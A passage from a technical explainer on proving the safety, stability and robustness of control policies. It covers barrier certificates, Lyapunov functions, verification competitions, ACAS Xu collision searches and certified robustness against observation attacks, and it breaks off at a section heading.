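Following sets step by step proves safety only up to the last step computed, unless the tool finds that a new set lies entirely inside earlier ones. A barrier certificate can prove safety for all time without following any run. It is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

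- B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s;
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s;
- if B(s) ≤ 0, then B(f(s, π(s))) ≤ 0.

A run begins with B ≤ 0, and by the third condition no step can take it from there to a state with B > 0. Every unsafe state has B > 0, so the run never reaches one. In continuous time, where the dynamics give a rate of change ds/dt = f(s, π(s)), a sufficient replacement for the third condition is

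∇B(s) · f(s, π(s)) < 0 wherever B(s) = 0.

This means that B is falling at every point of the boundary, so a run that touches the boundary turns back.

The example above has a simple barrier certificate, B(x) = x² − 1.21. Starting states lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so x² ≤ 1.21 and B(x) ≤ 0. Unsafe states have |x| ≥ 1.5, so B(x) ≥ 1.04. If B(x) ≤ 0, then after one step

B(0.7x) = 0.49x² − 1.21 ≤ 0.49 × 1.21 − 1.21 < 0.

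Three inequalities about a single step prove that x never reaches 1.5, whereas the box calculation failed at the fifth step. The proof for toy Pong also works by induction, but over returns of the ball instead of steps.

The third condition contains f, so a barrier certificate that is valid in one environment can fail in another. For example, B(x) = x² − 25 satisfies the condition under f₁ but not under f₂, the other environment from the previous section, because f₂ moves the state from 5 to 5.1.

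Finding a suitable B is the hard part. Common methods search among polynomials or train a neural network to satisfy the conditions. A failed search doesn't show that the policy is unsafe, because the chosen family of functions may not contain a valid certificate. Training guarantees nothing at unsampled states, so a solver has to check the trained function. Manganaris and colleagues describe methods that adjust the search when this check fails. Barrier certificates also cover fewer requirements than temporal logic does. They show that a run stays out of a region, but proving that it reaches a goal requires a different certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, which has to decrease along every run.

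### What current tools can verify

The best public record of what reachability tools can do comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" whose organizers run all the tools on the same hardware and don't rank them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition of the competition's category for neural network controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. CORA represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, which generalize zonotopes to curved shapes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the dynamics. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the dynamics, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes. The table shows selected results.

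| Benchmark | State variables | Requirement | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | Keep a safe distance for 5 s | All four tools proved it (0.1 to 3.2 s) |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | Reach a target within 10 s | Three tools proved it (7 to 11 s) |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" policy | 4 | Stay within limits for 1 s | CROWN-Reach (67 s) and JuliaReach (825 s) proved it |
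| Robot navigation, standard policy | 4 | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal at 6 s | CORA (412 s) and CROWN-Reach (135 s) proved it |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Climb to a set altitude and hold it, within 5 s | CORA (33 s) and CROWN-Reach (3,466 s) proved it |
| Airplane | 12 | Stay within limits for 2 s | Three tools found a violation (2 to 7 s) |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Stand almost still at the centre from 8 to 10 s | CORA proved it from a smaller starting set (227 s) |
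| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Obey a speed limit for 40 s | No tool proved it |

The number of state variables doesn't predict the difficulty well. CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds, but it could verify the 4-variable cart-pole only after each variable's starting range was shrunk to 40% of the benchmark's range, which leaves less than 3% of the starting volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the cart-pole is hard because its policy acts so often. It makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 cycles in a 10-second run. The cart-pole proof is still much stronger than the ten-step proof from 2018, because it uses nonlinear equations that include friction at the hinge.

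The docking benchmark has linear dynamics, and simulated runs appear to be safe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the verification failure to the benchmark's requirement, a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The margin is also very small. In one corner of the starting set, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second where the limit is 0.403, so a computed reachable set that is slightly too large breaks the limit. JuliaReach succeeded when the range of starting speeds was half as wide.

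The way a policy is trained can make it much easier to verify. The navigation benchmark has two policies with the same architecture, one trained in the standard way and one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard policy and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on sets.

Some results for the same policy changed with the assumptions about its environment. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend, leaves the pilot some choice of acceleration. The tools that attempted this problem simplified it by assuming that the pilot always picks the middle value or always picks the worst one. For an initial vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe with the middle value and found a violation with the worst. On the pendulum benchmark, the result depended on how often the policy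 updates its action. The benchmark specifies an update every 0.05 seconds, with the action held in between, and three tools proved that this policy meets its requirement. The immrax tool can only model continuous updates, under which the same network fails the requirement.

The 2025 edition used the same benchmarks, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) report on five tools, the fifth being NNV. NNV verified cruise control in 27 seconds and the single pendulum in 99 seconds, after dividing the pendulum's starting states into 1,400 regions, but the sets it computed were too large to settle several of the other benchmarks. Progress since then has mostly been in speed. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, but Sasaki and colleagues say the verified, falsified and unresolved cases are essentially the same. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons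 and five hidden layers.

Every benchmark gives its dynamics as equations. The organizers share them in a plain format such as MATLAB functions, from which each team extracts the differential equations, and supply most of the networks in ONNX, a standard file format. For the quadrotor, they provide 12 equations, the mass, the moments of inertia and the strength of gravity. The unicycle is unusual because its equations include an unknown disturbance of at most 0.0001. Manganaris and colleagues consider set-based methods fundamentally limited by their dependence on highly accurate, deterministic models, and note that most demonstrations so far have been in small simulated systems.

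## How is stability proved when the dynamics are known?

A stability proof has to cover all future time, because a run that has come close to the goal could still drift away later. Control engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which depends on the state, is lowest at the goal and falls along every run. As with a barrier certificate, a condition on a single step is then enough to prove the property for runs of any length.

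### Lyapunov's conditions

With the goal at 0 and time divided into steps, V has to satisfy three conditions:

- V(0) = 0;
- V(s) > 0 for every other state s;
- V(f(s, π(s))) < V(s) for every state s other than 0.

In continuous time, where ds/dt = f(s, π(s)), the third condition becomes

∇V(s) · f(s, π(s)) < 0 for every s other than 0.

Only the third condition, the decrease condition, involves the dynamics f. The first two concern V alone, and a designer can choose a form of V that satisfies them automatically.

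Abate describes a Lyapunov function as a kind of stored energy and notes that engineers have usually built such functions by hand from the physics of the system. A pendulum with friction, for instance, loses energy as it swings until it hangs still, where its energy is lowest. Computer scientists prove that a program terminates in much the same way, by finding a quantity that falls at every step and can't fall forever.

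The environment f₁ from the earlier sections, with the policy u = −0.5x, gives x′ = 0.7x. Take V(x) = x². It is 0 at the goal and positive elsewhere, and after one step

V(0.7x) = 0.49x² < x² for every x other than 0.

V therefore loses 51% of its value at every step and is below 1% of its starting value after seven steps. The state can't move further from the goal, because that would increase V, and it converges to the goal because V shrinks to 0. These are the two parts of the textbook definition of stability.

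Verifiers usually check a slightly stronger condition, V(f(s, π(s))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(s), for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. After t steps, V is then at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so it can't level off above 0.

### From a falling function to a region of attraction

Most Lyapunov functions decrease only in part of the state space. Under f₂, where the same policy gives x′ = 1.1x − 0.4 for x above 1, V = x² decreases exactly when 0 < |x| < 4. The set where V < 16 is the region of attraction found earlier. If a verifier requires V to drop by at least 10% per step, the condition holds only up to |x| = 2.64. The certified region is smaller than the true one, although every state in the certified region converges.

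In more than one dimension, a run can leave the area where V has been shown to fall. Suppose V = x² + 4y² and a verifier has shown that V falls from every state in the box where x and y both lie between −2 and 2. A run could start at (0, 1.5), where V = 9, and jump to (2.9, 0), where V = 8.41. V has fallen, but the run is now outside the box, where the verifier hasn't checked whether V keeps falling.

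The remedy is to use a level set, the set of all states where V is below some number ρ. The set V < 4 fits inside this box. A run that starts in this set can't leave it, because V would first have to rise to 4. V therefore keeps falling and the run converges, so the whole set belongs to the region of attraction.

### Sum-of-squares and the cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues used this approach for the cart-pole. Their first tree earned a perfect reward but wasn't stable, so they replaced the neural network teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR), which calculates actions from the equations of motion instead of learning them by trial and error. It approximates the dynamics as linear along a planned run, finds the actions that minimize a quadratic cost, and repeats this with the improved plan. They planned 50 steps ahead with three repetitions. This teacher needs a model of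 the dynamics, but they point out that the stability proof needs one too.

They also let the policy vary the size of its push, because a policy that can only push left or right with a fixed force never applies zero force and so can't hold the cart-pole still at the goal. The new tree has one test and two leaves, and each leaf sets the size of the push with a linear function of the state. This tree also earned the full reward of 200. Only one leaf applies near the goal, so the policy there is a single linear rule.

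To find V and prove that it falls, they used sum-of-squares optimization, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares. For example, x² − x + 1 equals (x − ½)² + ¾, which is positive for every x. The interval method described earlier had to split the range from 0 to 1 to prove this, and its proof covered only that range. A computer can search for such a rewriting efficiently because the search is a convex optimization problem. The search can fail, however, because some polynomials that are never negative aren't sums of squares.

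The proof had two stages. They first chose a quadratic V that satisfies Lyapunov's conditions for a linear approximation of the closed loop. They then looked for the largest level set on which the same V falls under more accurate dynamics. Write V̇(s) for ∇V(s) · f(s, π(s)), the rate at which V changes. The solver looks for the largest ρ for which some polynomial λ(s), never negative, satisfies

λ(s) V̇(s) + (ρ − V(s)) ‖s‖² ≤ 0 for all s.

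Inside the level set, where V(s) < ρ, the second term is positive for every s other than 0. The first term then has to be negative, which means that V falls. Outside the level set the second term is negative, so the inequality leaves room for V to rise. (The paper's explanation of its inequality swaps these two cases.)

The one-variable system from *Underactuated Robotics*, in which x changes at the rate −x + x³, shows how this works. With V = x², the rate of change is V̇ = −2x² + 2x⁴. Choosing λ = ½ gives

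½(−2x² + 2x⁴) + (ρ − x²)x² = (ρ − 1)x².

For ρ = 0.9 this is −0.1x², the negative of a square, so it is never positive. The proof works up to ρ = 1, which gives the true region of attraction, the states strictly between −1 and 1. No choice of λ extends the proof beyond ρ = 1, because at x = 1 the system stands still and V̇ = 0.

For the cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues approximated the dynamics with a degree-5 Taylor polynomial. The solver found ρ = 3.75 in 3.9 seconds. Because ρ depends on how V is scaled, they also report a box inside the region, in which all four state variables are within 0.03 of the goal. For the pole's angle, that is about 1.7°. Test runs start from a box that extends to 0.05 in each variable and has nearly eight times the volume, so this result doesn't guarantee convergence from every starting state used in the tests.

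Like the ten-step proof with its linear approximation, this proof strictly applies only to the approximate system, because it doesn't bound the error. The polynomial is much closer to the original equations than the linear approximation, though. For the sine alone, θ − θ³/6 + θ⁵/120 is off by less than 4 billionths at 12°. The goal is also stable under the original equations, because they have the same linear part as the polynomial, and that part dominates very close to the goal. But the size of the certified region doesn't carry over to them without a bound on the error. Bastani and colleagues write that one could include such a bound, or rewrite the dynamics exactly as a polynomial system.

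The tree raises a separate problem. Bastani and colleagues take the level set computed for one leaf's linear rule and keep only the part where the tree uses that leaf, but they don't show that runs stay in that part. A run could cross the tree's threshold while V is still falling, and the other leaf's rule would then apply. Choosing ρ small enough for the whole level set to fit inside the leaf's region would prevent this.

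Sum-of-squares optimization requires much more computation as the number of state variables grows. To write a polynomial of degree 6 as a sum of squares, the solver uses a matrix with one row and one column for each product of variables up to degree 3. There are 35 of these products for 4 variables and 455 for 12.

### Training a policy together with its Lyapunov function

In 2018 Bastani and colleagues knew of only one method for verifying the stability of neural policies, which was to check the decrease condition on a fine grid of states. When they tried a method of this kind on the cart-pole, after more than ten minutes it had verified a region with 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume of the region their own method verified.

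Later methods train the policy and V together, so that the policy comes with a function that proves its stability. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, build as many of the conditions as possible into the formulas. If φ is a neural network and u* is the action that holds the system at the goal, the policy is

π(s) = φ(s) − φ(0) + u*, cut off at the limits of the motor.

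At the goal the two network terms cancel, so the action is exactly u* whatever the network's weights are. The simpler of their two forms for V is

V(s) = sᵀ(εI + RᵀR)s,

where R is a matrix that the training adjusts, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. This is 0 at the goal and positive everywhere else for any R. The other form adds a neural network and has the same property. Training then only has to achieve the decrease condition, which it does in a loop:

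1. Sample states from a box around the goal and move each one in the direction that makes it violate the decrease condition more.
2. Add the violating states to the training data.
3. Adjust the policy and V to reduce the violations in the data, and return to step 1.

Earlier versions of this loop used a formal solver to find the violations, which was slow. Yang and colleagues found that the search in step 1, which takes little compute, was enough, so the verifier only has to run after training. They also add a training term that rewards a large region of attraction. Shi and colleagues, whose work is described below, note that without such a term, training could meet the condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing.

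The condition that they verify also differs from earlier work. Verifiers of this type work on boxes, whereas the region of attraction is a level set whose shape depends on V. Earlier methods therefore proved that V falls everywhere in a box B and then took the largest level set that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues require instead that for every s in B at least one of the following is true:

- V(s) ≥ ρ, so s lies outside the claimed region;
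- V(f(s, π(s))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(s), and the next state f(s, π(s)) is still in B.

The certified region is then the part of B where V < ρ. States outside it no longer have to meet the decrease condition, and the region may extend to the sides of the box. Yang and colleagues give the example of a two-dimensional system whose state shrinks by 10% per step, with V = x² + y² and a square box. The old method certifies only the inscribed circle, while the new one certifies the whole square. The circle covers 79% of the square, but with six state variables the corresponding ball fills only 8% of its box.

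For a quadrotor drone, only the new condition led to a proof. The old condition failed even during training, because the search always found another violation in the box.

### Checking the decrease condition

Yang and colleagues use α,β-CROWN for the final check, with the policy, the dynamics and V combined in one function of the state s. The verifier works backwards from the function's output and replaces each nonlinear operation with lines or planes above and below it, as described earlier for the ReLU. For a sine, these are chords and tangents. The result is a linear function of s that lies below the quantity to be proved positive. Its lowest value on a box is easy to compute because a linear function always reaches its minimum at a corner.

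The system x′ = 0.7x with V = x² shows the advantage over separate bounds. The task is to prove that V(x) − V(0.7x) = x² − 0.49x² is positive for x between 1 and 2. Separate bounds give x² ≥ 1 and 0.49x² ≤ 1.96, so the difference is at least −0.96, which proves nothing. A tangent and a chord give

x² ≥ 3x − 2.25

0.49x² ≤ 0.49(3x − 2)

and therefore a difference of at least 1.53x − 1.27. At x = 1, its lowest point, this is 0.26, which completes the proof without splitting the interval.

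If the bound isn't good enough, the verifier splits the box. Under Li and colleagues' rule, it multiplies the box's width along each variable by that variable's coefficient in the linear bound, then cuts along the variable with the largest product. A smaller box that lies entirely outside the level set needs no further check. Yang and colleagues repeat the verification with different values of ρ to find the largest one that works.

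These bounds fail at the goal, because V is 0 there and can't fall any further. In the same example, on a small box from 0 to h, the tangent at the midpoint and the chord bound the decrease below by 0.51hx − h²/4, which is negative at x = 0 for every h. Splitting the box further shrinks the shortfall but never removes it. Li and colleagues describe two ways around this. In discrete time one can allow a tiny tolerance in the decrease condition, and in continuous time one can leave out a small level set around the goal. The proof then shows that every run from the large level set enters the small one in finite time and stays there, so convergence to the goal needs a separate argument for the small set.

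In continuous time, the verifier must also bound the gradient of V, which it does by including the gradient's calculation in the computation it bounds. Where the level set meets a side of the box, the verifier must also show that the motion doesn't point out of the box.

A sound verifier doesn't help if it checks the wrong region. Yang and colleagues found this mistake in the code for a 2023 method by Wu and colleagues, which had certified a policy for a vertical take-off aircraft with six state variables. The code was meant to skip only states in which all six variables were within 0.1 of the goal, but it skipped every state in which at least one was. In a box that extends 1 from the goal in each variable, this excludes about 47% of the volume. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, it could no longer successfully train a policy for this aircraft.

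### Policies that see only part of the state

The proofs described so far assume that the policy receives the exact state. Yang and colleagues also verified policies that receive only sensor readings (output feedback), and they describe these as the first such proofs for neural policies. A second network, the observer, estimates the state. At each step it predicts the next state with the dynamics f, then corrects the prediction using the difference between the actual and expected sensor readings. The system therefore needs the model at run time as well as for the proof.

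A proof has to show that both the state and the estimation error shrink to 0, which doubles the number of variables. It also needs an equation for the sensor. In one example, a quadrotor has to hold a constant height using a lidar (a laser distance sensor) with six beams and a range of 5 metres. The sensor equation divides by a cosine and cuts off readings at 5 metres. Sum-of-squares methods can't handle the cut-off because it isn't a polynomial. The proof allows for a wrong initial estimate but not for noise in the readings.

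In the other example, the policy must balance a pendulum upright from its angle alone. The motor can produce only a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so it can't hold the pendulum still more than about 19° from upright. Earlier work on neural policies that used the full state allowed more than eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal.

### Making policies easier to verify

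The lidar quadrotor took 8.9 hours to verify. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute such times to the training method, which removes violations at individual states. This makes the decrease condition true, or nearly so, but doesn't make the verifier's bounds tight enough to prove it quickly.

They therefore train on boxes instead of single states. The verifier computes its bound for a box using simple operations, so they can calculate how the bound changes with each weight in the networks and adjust the weights to improve it. Training starts with tens of thousands of boxes that cover the whole region, and the program splits those it can't yet verify. By the end, it can verify between 94% and almost 100% of the boxes directly. It then passes all the boxes to α,β-CROWN, which splits the remaining ones further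 until the proof is complete.

The table compares the two training methods. The last column shows the share of the examined box that the certified region fills under the newer method, calculated from the volumes and box sizes that Shi and colleagues report.

| System | Variables | Verification time, trained on states | Verification time, trained on boxes | Growth of certified region | Share of box certified |
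|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 times | 88% |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 1.1 times | 58% |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 2.0 times | 52% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 2.7 s | – | 8% |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | 16 s | – | 0.9% |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 16 times | 1.0% |
| Quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164 times | 0.1% |

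The comparison is only approximate. For the six-variable quadrotor, Shi and colleagues list a box that allows twice as much tilt as the one in Yang and colleagues' own table, and their box for the pendulum with an angle sensor is also larger. The shorter times also depend on reusing the boxes from training. When the verifier started from the undivided box, it did not finish verifying the lidar quadrotor within 12 hours. Training took another 2 hours for that system and 1.5 hours for the other quadrotor.

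In their 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues report a smaller benefit from training on boxes, with a quadrotor policy trained this way being five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. They add that training on counterexamples typically needs a specially designed starting point.

Even with these improvements, the computation required rises steeply with the number of variables. α,β-CROWN examined about 134,000 boxes for the pendulum with an angle sensor, 154 million for the six-variable quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the lidar quadrotor. The networks are tiny, and the quadrotor policies in both papers have just two layers of eight neurons each. Both papers identify the number of state variables as their main limitation, and Shi and colleagues warn that verification may still fail after training.

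These quadrotors move only in a vertical plane. The reachability tools in the previous section handled a full quadrotor with 12 variables, but only for five seconds of flight, whereas a Lyapunov proof covers all future time. The policies often also work outside the region where they are certified. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the pendulum and the lidar quadrotor converged from many such states.

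All the proofs in the table assume known dynamics in discrete time. A real quadrotor moves continuously, so a rule for its position at the next step is normally an approximation, and a proof based on that rule doesn't cover the approximation's error.

### Lyapunov conditions as a network verification problem

Once the policy, the dynamics and V form a single calculation, general neural network verifiers can be applied to a Lyapunov condition. Their developers compare them in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN came first among the seven tools ranked. The tool's developers write that a new technique, which discards parts of a box that can't contain a violation, cuts the running time for neural Lyapunov functions by more than half, but this figure is their own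 and not a competition result.

Each task in the competition consists of a network file, a property to check and a time limit. There is no separate file for the dynamics, so a Lyapunov condition fits this format only if the network file includes them. If a small neural network has replaced the original equations to fit the format, the verifier proves stability for the approximate system. Applying the result to the original system requires a bound on the approximation error, as it did for the Taylor polynomial in the cart-pole proof.

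Under the competition's scoring, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organizers can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they generally don't know in advance whether a property is true. If two tools disagree, the one claiming a violation must produce a valid counterexample. An incorrect claim that a property holds can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a violation.

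## What does a proof of robustness establish, and what does it leave open?

A proof of local robustness shows that errors of up to ε in the policy's input can't change its action at a given state, but it doesn't show that the action is a good one.

### The largest safe ε for a decision tree

To find out how far the input can move from s₀ before the action changes, Bastani and colleagues take each leaf whose action differs from π(s₀) and look for the nearest state that the tree sends there:

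ε(s₀, leaf) = min ε, such that some state s passes every test on the path to the leaf and |sᵢ − s₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i.

This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. The minimum of these distances over all leaves with a different action is the largest safe ε. The policy is ε-robust at s₀ for every smaller value, and for every larger value some input changes the action. (The paper prints "max" in the linear program. With "max", ε could grow without limit, because a larger ε only loosens the constraints. The published values are finite, so the program itself presumably minimized.)

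Take a small tree that uses only the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω:

| Leaf | Tests | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ ≤ 0.02 and ω ≤ 0.3 | left |
| 2 | θ ≤ 0.02 and ω > 0.3 | right |
| 3 | θ > 0.02 and ω ≤ −0.4 | left |
| 4 | θ > 0.02 and ω > −0.4 | right |

At θ = −0.03 and ω = −0.5, the tree pushes left. To reach leaf 2, ω has to rise by 0.8. To reach leaf 4, θ has to rise by 0.05 and ω by 0.1. All coordinates may shift at once, so the distance to leaf 4 is the larger of its two shifts, 0.1. Leaf 3 is only 0.05 away, but its action is also "left", so reaching it doesn't change the action. The largest safe ε is therefore 0.1.

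For Atari Pong, the state consists of the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Bastani and colleagues calculated ε at five random states for their 769-node tree. The values ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each took less than 2.9 seconds to calculate. For the 7,967-node tree they trained without VIPER's weighting, each calculation took 36 to 40 seconds.

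### Checking a neural policy

A neural policy usually gives every action a score and takes the action with the highest one. To prove that the policy is ε-robust at s₀, a verifier must show that the chosen action's score stays above every other score for all inputs within ε of s₀. With three actions, this means finding the minimum of two differences, between the chosen action's score and each of the other two. Everett notes that solving such problems exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases.

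Bastani and colleagues compared their tree with a neural policy for Pong that they checked with Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks that Katz and colleagues published in 2017. Reluplex checks only whether a given ε is safe, so they ran it four times per state to find the largest safe ε to within 0.1. This took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the five states, and the fifth was unfinished after an hour. The tree's values of ε were accurate to 0.00001. The tree imitates a different neural policy, which plays from images, so the times compare two ways of obtaining a checkable policy.

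Verifiers for neural networks have improved greatly since then. In the 2025 competition described by Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT, which learns from conflicting choices much as Z3 does. PyRAT, in third place, accounts for the rounding errors of computer arithmetic, which can otherwise make a verifier unsound. A typical task in the competition is to prove local robustness for one image. The benchmarks include CIFAR-100, whose images have 3,072 input values, compared with eight variables for Pong. The tasks in a benchmark may take at most six hours in total, so a benchmark with 100 tasks can allow 3.6 minutes for each. The organizers gave no bonus for speed, and their ranking doesn't include Reluplex, so we can't tell from it how much faster the new tools would be on the Pong policy. For larger networks, the NNV tool also offers a statistical method, but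 its guarantee is only probabilistic.

### Robust policies that fail

A policy that always pushes the cart left is perfectly robust, because it has no leaf with a different action and so its largest safe ε is infinite at every state. It still drops the pole every time. A policy that reacts to its input can also be robust and still wrong, if it takes a bad action throughout a region.

A policy that chooses among discrete actions, such as left and right, can't be robust at every state unless it always chooses the same action. At the points where it switches between actions, a perturbation within ε can change its choice, however small ε is. Anyone proving robustness for a useful policy therefore has to choose the states at which to prove it.

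When actions are continuous, robustness means that a small input error changes the action only a little, and this can conflict with stability. Take the environment f₁ from earlier, x′ = 1.2x + u, with a policy u = −kx. An input error of 0.1 changes the action by 0.1k, so a small k makes the policy more robust. The closed loop is x′ = (1.2 − k)x, which converges only if k is between 0.2 and 2.2. At k = 0.1 the policy is five times less sensitive than the original with k = 0.5, but the state grows by 10% per step. The lower limit of 0.2 comes from the 1.2 in f₁, so one can't tell from the policy alone how small k can be without losing stability.

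A small ε isn't necessarily a fault either. When the ball in Pong is moving away from the paddle, a sensor error that changes the action may do no harm, but the robustness calculation doesn't distinguish such moments from critical ones.

### Choosing ε and the states to check

The right value of ε depends on the sensors. Suppose a cart-pole's angle sensor is accurate to 0.001 radians and the controller estimates the angular velocity from two readings taken 0.02 seconds apart. The difference between the readings can be off by 0.002 radians, so the velocity can be off by 0.002 / 0.02 = 0.1 radians per second, which is numerically 100 times the angle error. If a check uses the same ε for both variables, it either misses most of the velocity error or requires the policy to tolerate angle errors much larger than the sensor makes. Engineers can correct this by rescaling the variables, but only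 if they know how accurate the sensors are.

The choice of states matters just as much. Five random states of Pong may include combinations of ball and paddle positions that never occur in a game, and may omit the states that decide the game. The policy and the environment together determine which states occur. Recording those states requires at least a simulator, and proving that no others occur requires a reachability analysis like those described earlier.

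### ACAS Xu: sound rules, unsafe encounters

ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system, uses 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. It selects one based on its previous command and the time until the aircraft and an intruder are at the same altitude. When Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, they proved for most of these networks that the system commands a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

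Bak and Tran nevertheless found collisions once they added the motion of the aircraft. In one, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within its range of 60,760 feet, about 18.5 kilometres, but the turn comes too late because the aircraft is slow and the intruder is fast. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding a command that forbids turning. Checking only a rule that requires a turn would not have revealed the problem.

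Local robustness would not have prevented these collisions. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, so the collisions happen with no sensor error. If the networks were ε-robust at every state of such an encounter, the aircraft would also collide under every sensor error up to ε.

In another encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the command changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder crosses the line directly behind the aircraft, and the network's angle input jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. The two directions are physically almost identical, but their input values are 2π apart, so a robustness check with a small ε around one does not cover the other.

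### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran call their method quantized state backreachability. It starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. Divide all collision states into cells. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, this gives 1,267,200 cells, including the choice of previous command and whether the aircraft differ in altitude beforehand.
2. For each cell, calculate the exact set of states one second earlier. This is possible because the turn rate stays constant between commands, which makes the equations linear.
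3. Round the states in this set to a grid and run the network once for each grid point. Keep only the parts where the network gives the command that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from step 2. If no earlier states remain, the cell is safe. If the search arrives at a state where the intruder is still out of range, there is a path from a permitted start to a collision.

The method only has to run the networks, so it works for any size or type of network. But it analyzes a system that rounds its inputs, so when it finds a collision, Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks. If the collision disappears, they halve the grid steps and search again. They prove that this process ends either with a real collision or with a proof that the rounded system is safe.

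The safety proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second covered 3.7 million cells and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The guarantee applies only if the aircraft rounds its inputs in the same way as the proof. The proof checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran write that slightly enlarging the sets would extend the analysis to continuous time.

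An earlier method that followed the states forwards needed 227 processor hours for a simpler system related to ACAS Xu with fixed speeds. Bak and Tran proved their larger system safe at the same fixed speeds in 60.6 seconds, which is at most about two processor hours on their server.

### Certifying the reward of a whole run

Some researchers have extended robustness proofs from single actions to whole runs without writing down the dynamics. They consider an attacker who changes what the policy observes but not the true state, and they prove a lower bound on the reward the policy still earns.

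In a deterministic environment, if a policy is ε-robust at every state of a run, errors of up to ε in its observations at each step change none of its actions, so the run and its reward stay the same. However, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, note that this guarantee becomes worthless or impractical to compute as soon as robustness fails at a single step. Since useful policies have switching points, such a failure is likely during a long run.

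Their own method, policy smoothing, allows some actions to change. The policy adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before it chooses an action. The attacker may adapt to everything that has happened so far, but the total size of its changes over the whole run, √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …), must not exceed a budget B. If the smoothed policy succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks it, then under attack it succeeds with probability at least

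Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, with p = 95% and B = σ, this gives Φ(1.645 − 1) = 74%. With B = 2σ it gives 36%.

The proof works because an attack that shifts the noisy observations by a small amount compared with σ leaves their distribution largely unchanged. The difference between the original and shifted distributions limits how much the probability of success can change, whatever the policy and the environment do with the observations. Kumar and colleagues show that even an adaptive attacker can do no more damage than one that uses its whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation. The theorem requires no assumptions about the environment. They also construct a case in which the attack does exactly as much damage as the bound permits, so a better general bound would need further assumptions.

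The value of p has to come from actual runs. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of each task and calculated bounds with 95% confidence. For the cart-pole and for a version of Pong that ends after one point, the guaranteed average reward was higher than what unprotected policies earned under a real attack. For a full game of Pong, the certificates were much weaker.

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead limits the attacker to a change of ε at each step. Over H steps these changes can add up to ε√H, so the guarantee weakens as runs get longer. With σ = 0.2, ε = 0.02 and 100 steps, ε√H equals σ, and one of the paper's certificates guarantees that the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the reward without an attack. With 400 steps, it guarantees only the 2nd percentile.

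They also certify single actions. Their smoothed policy averages the estimated future reward of each action over many noisy copies of the state and picks the best. The larger the gap between the best and second-best action, the larger the change that provably leaves the choice unaffected. If these averages are 0.8 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.2, the safe distance is

(0.2 / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.8) − Φ⁻¹(0.6)) = 0.059.

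A search program can use these distances to work out which actions an attacker could cause at each step. It tries all of them in the simulator, follows every resulting run and reports the lowest reward. This is close to a proof of correctness, but it works only in deterministic environments and covers only runs from the state where the search starts. The averages are also estimates from random samples, so the result holds with high confidence, not certainty.

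Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods in this way. On Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, the guaranteed reward often equalled the reward under an actual attack, so the bound could not have been higher. On Pong, they obtained guarantees above zero only for small attacks.

### Later certificates

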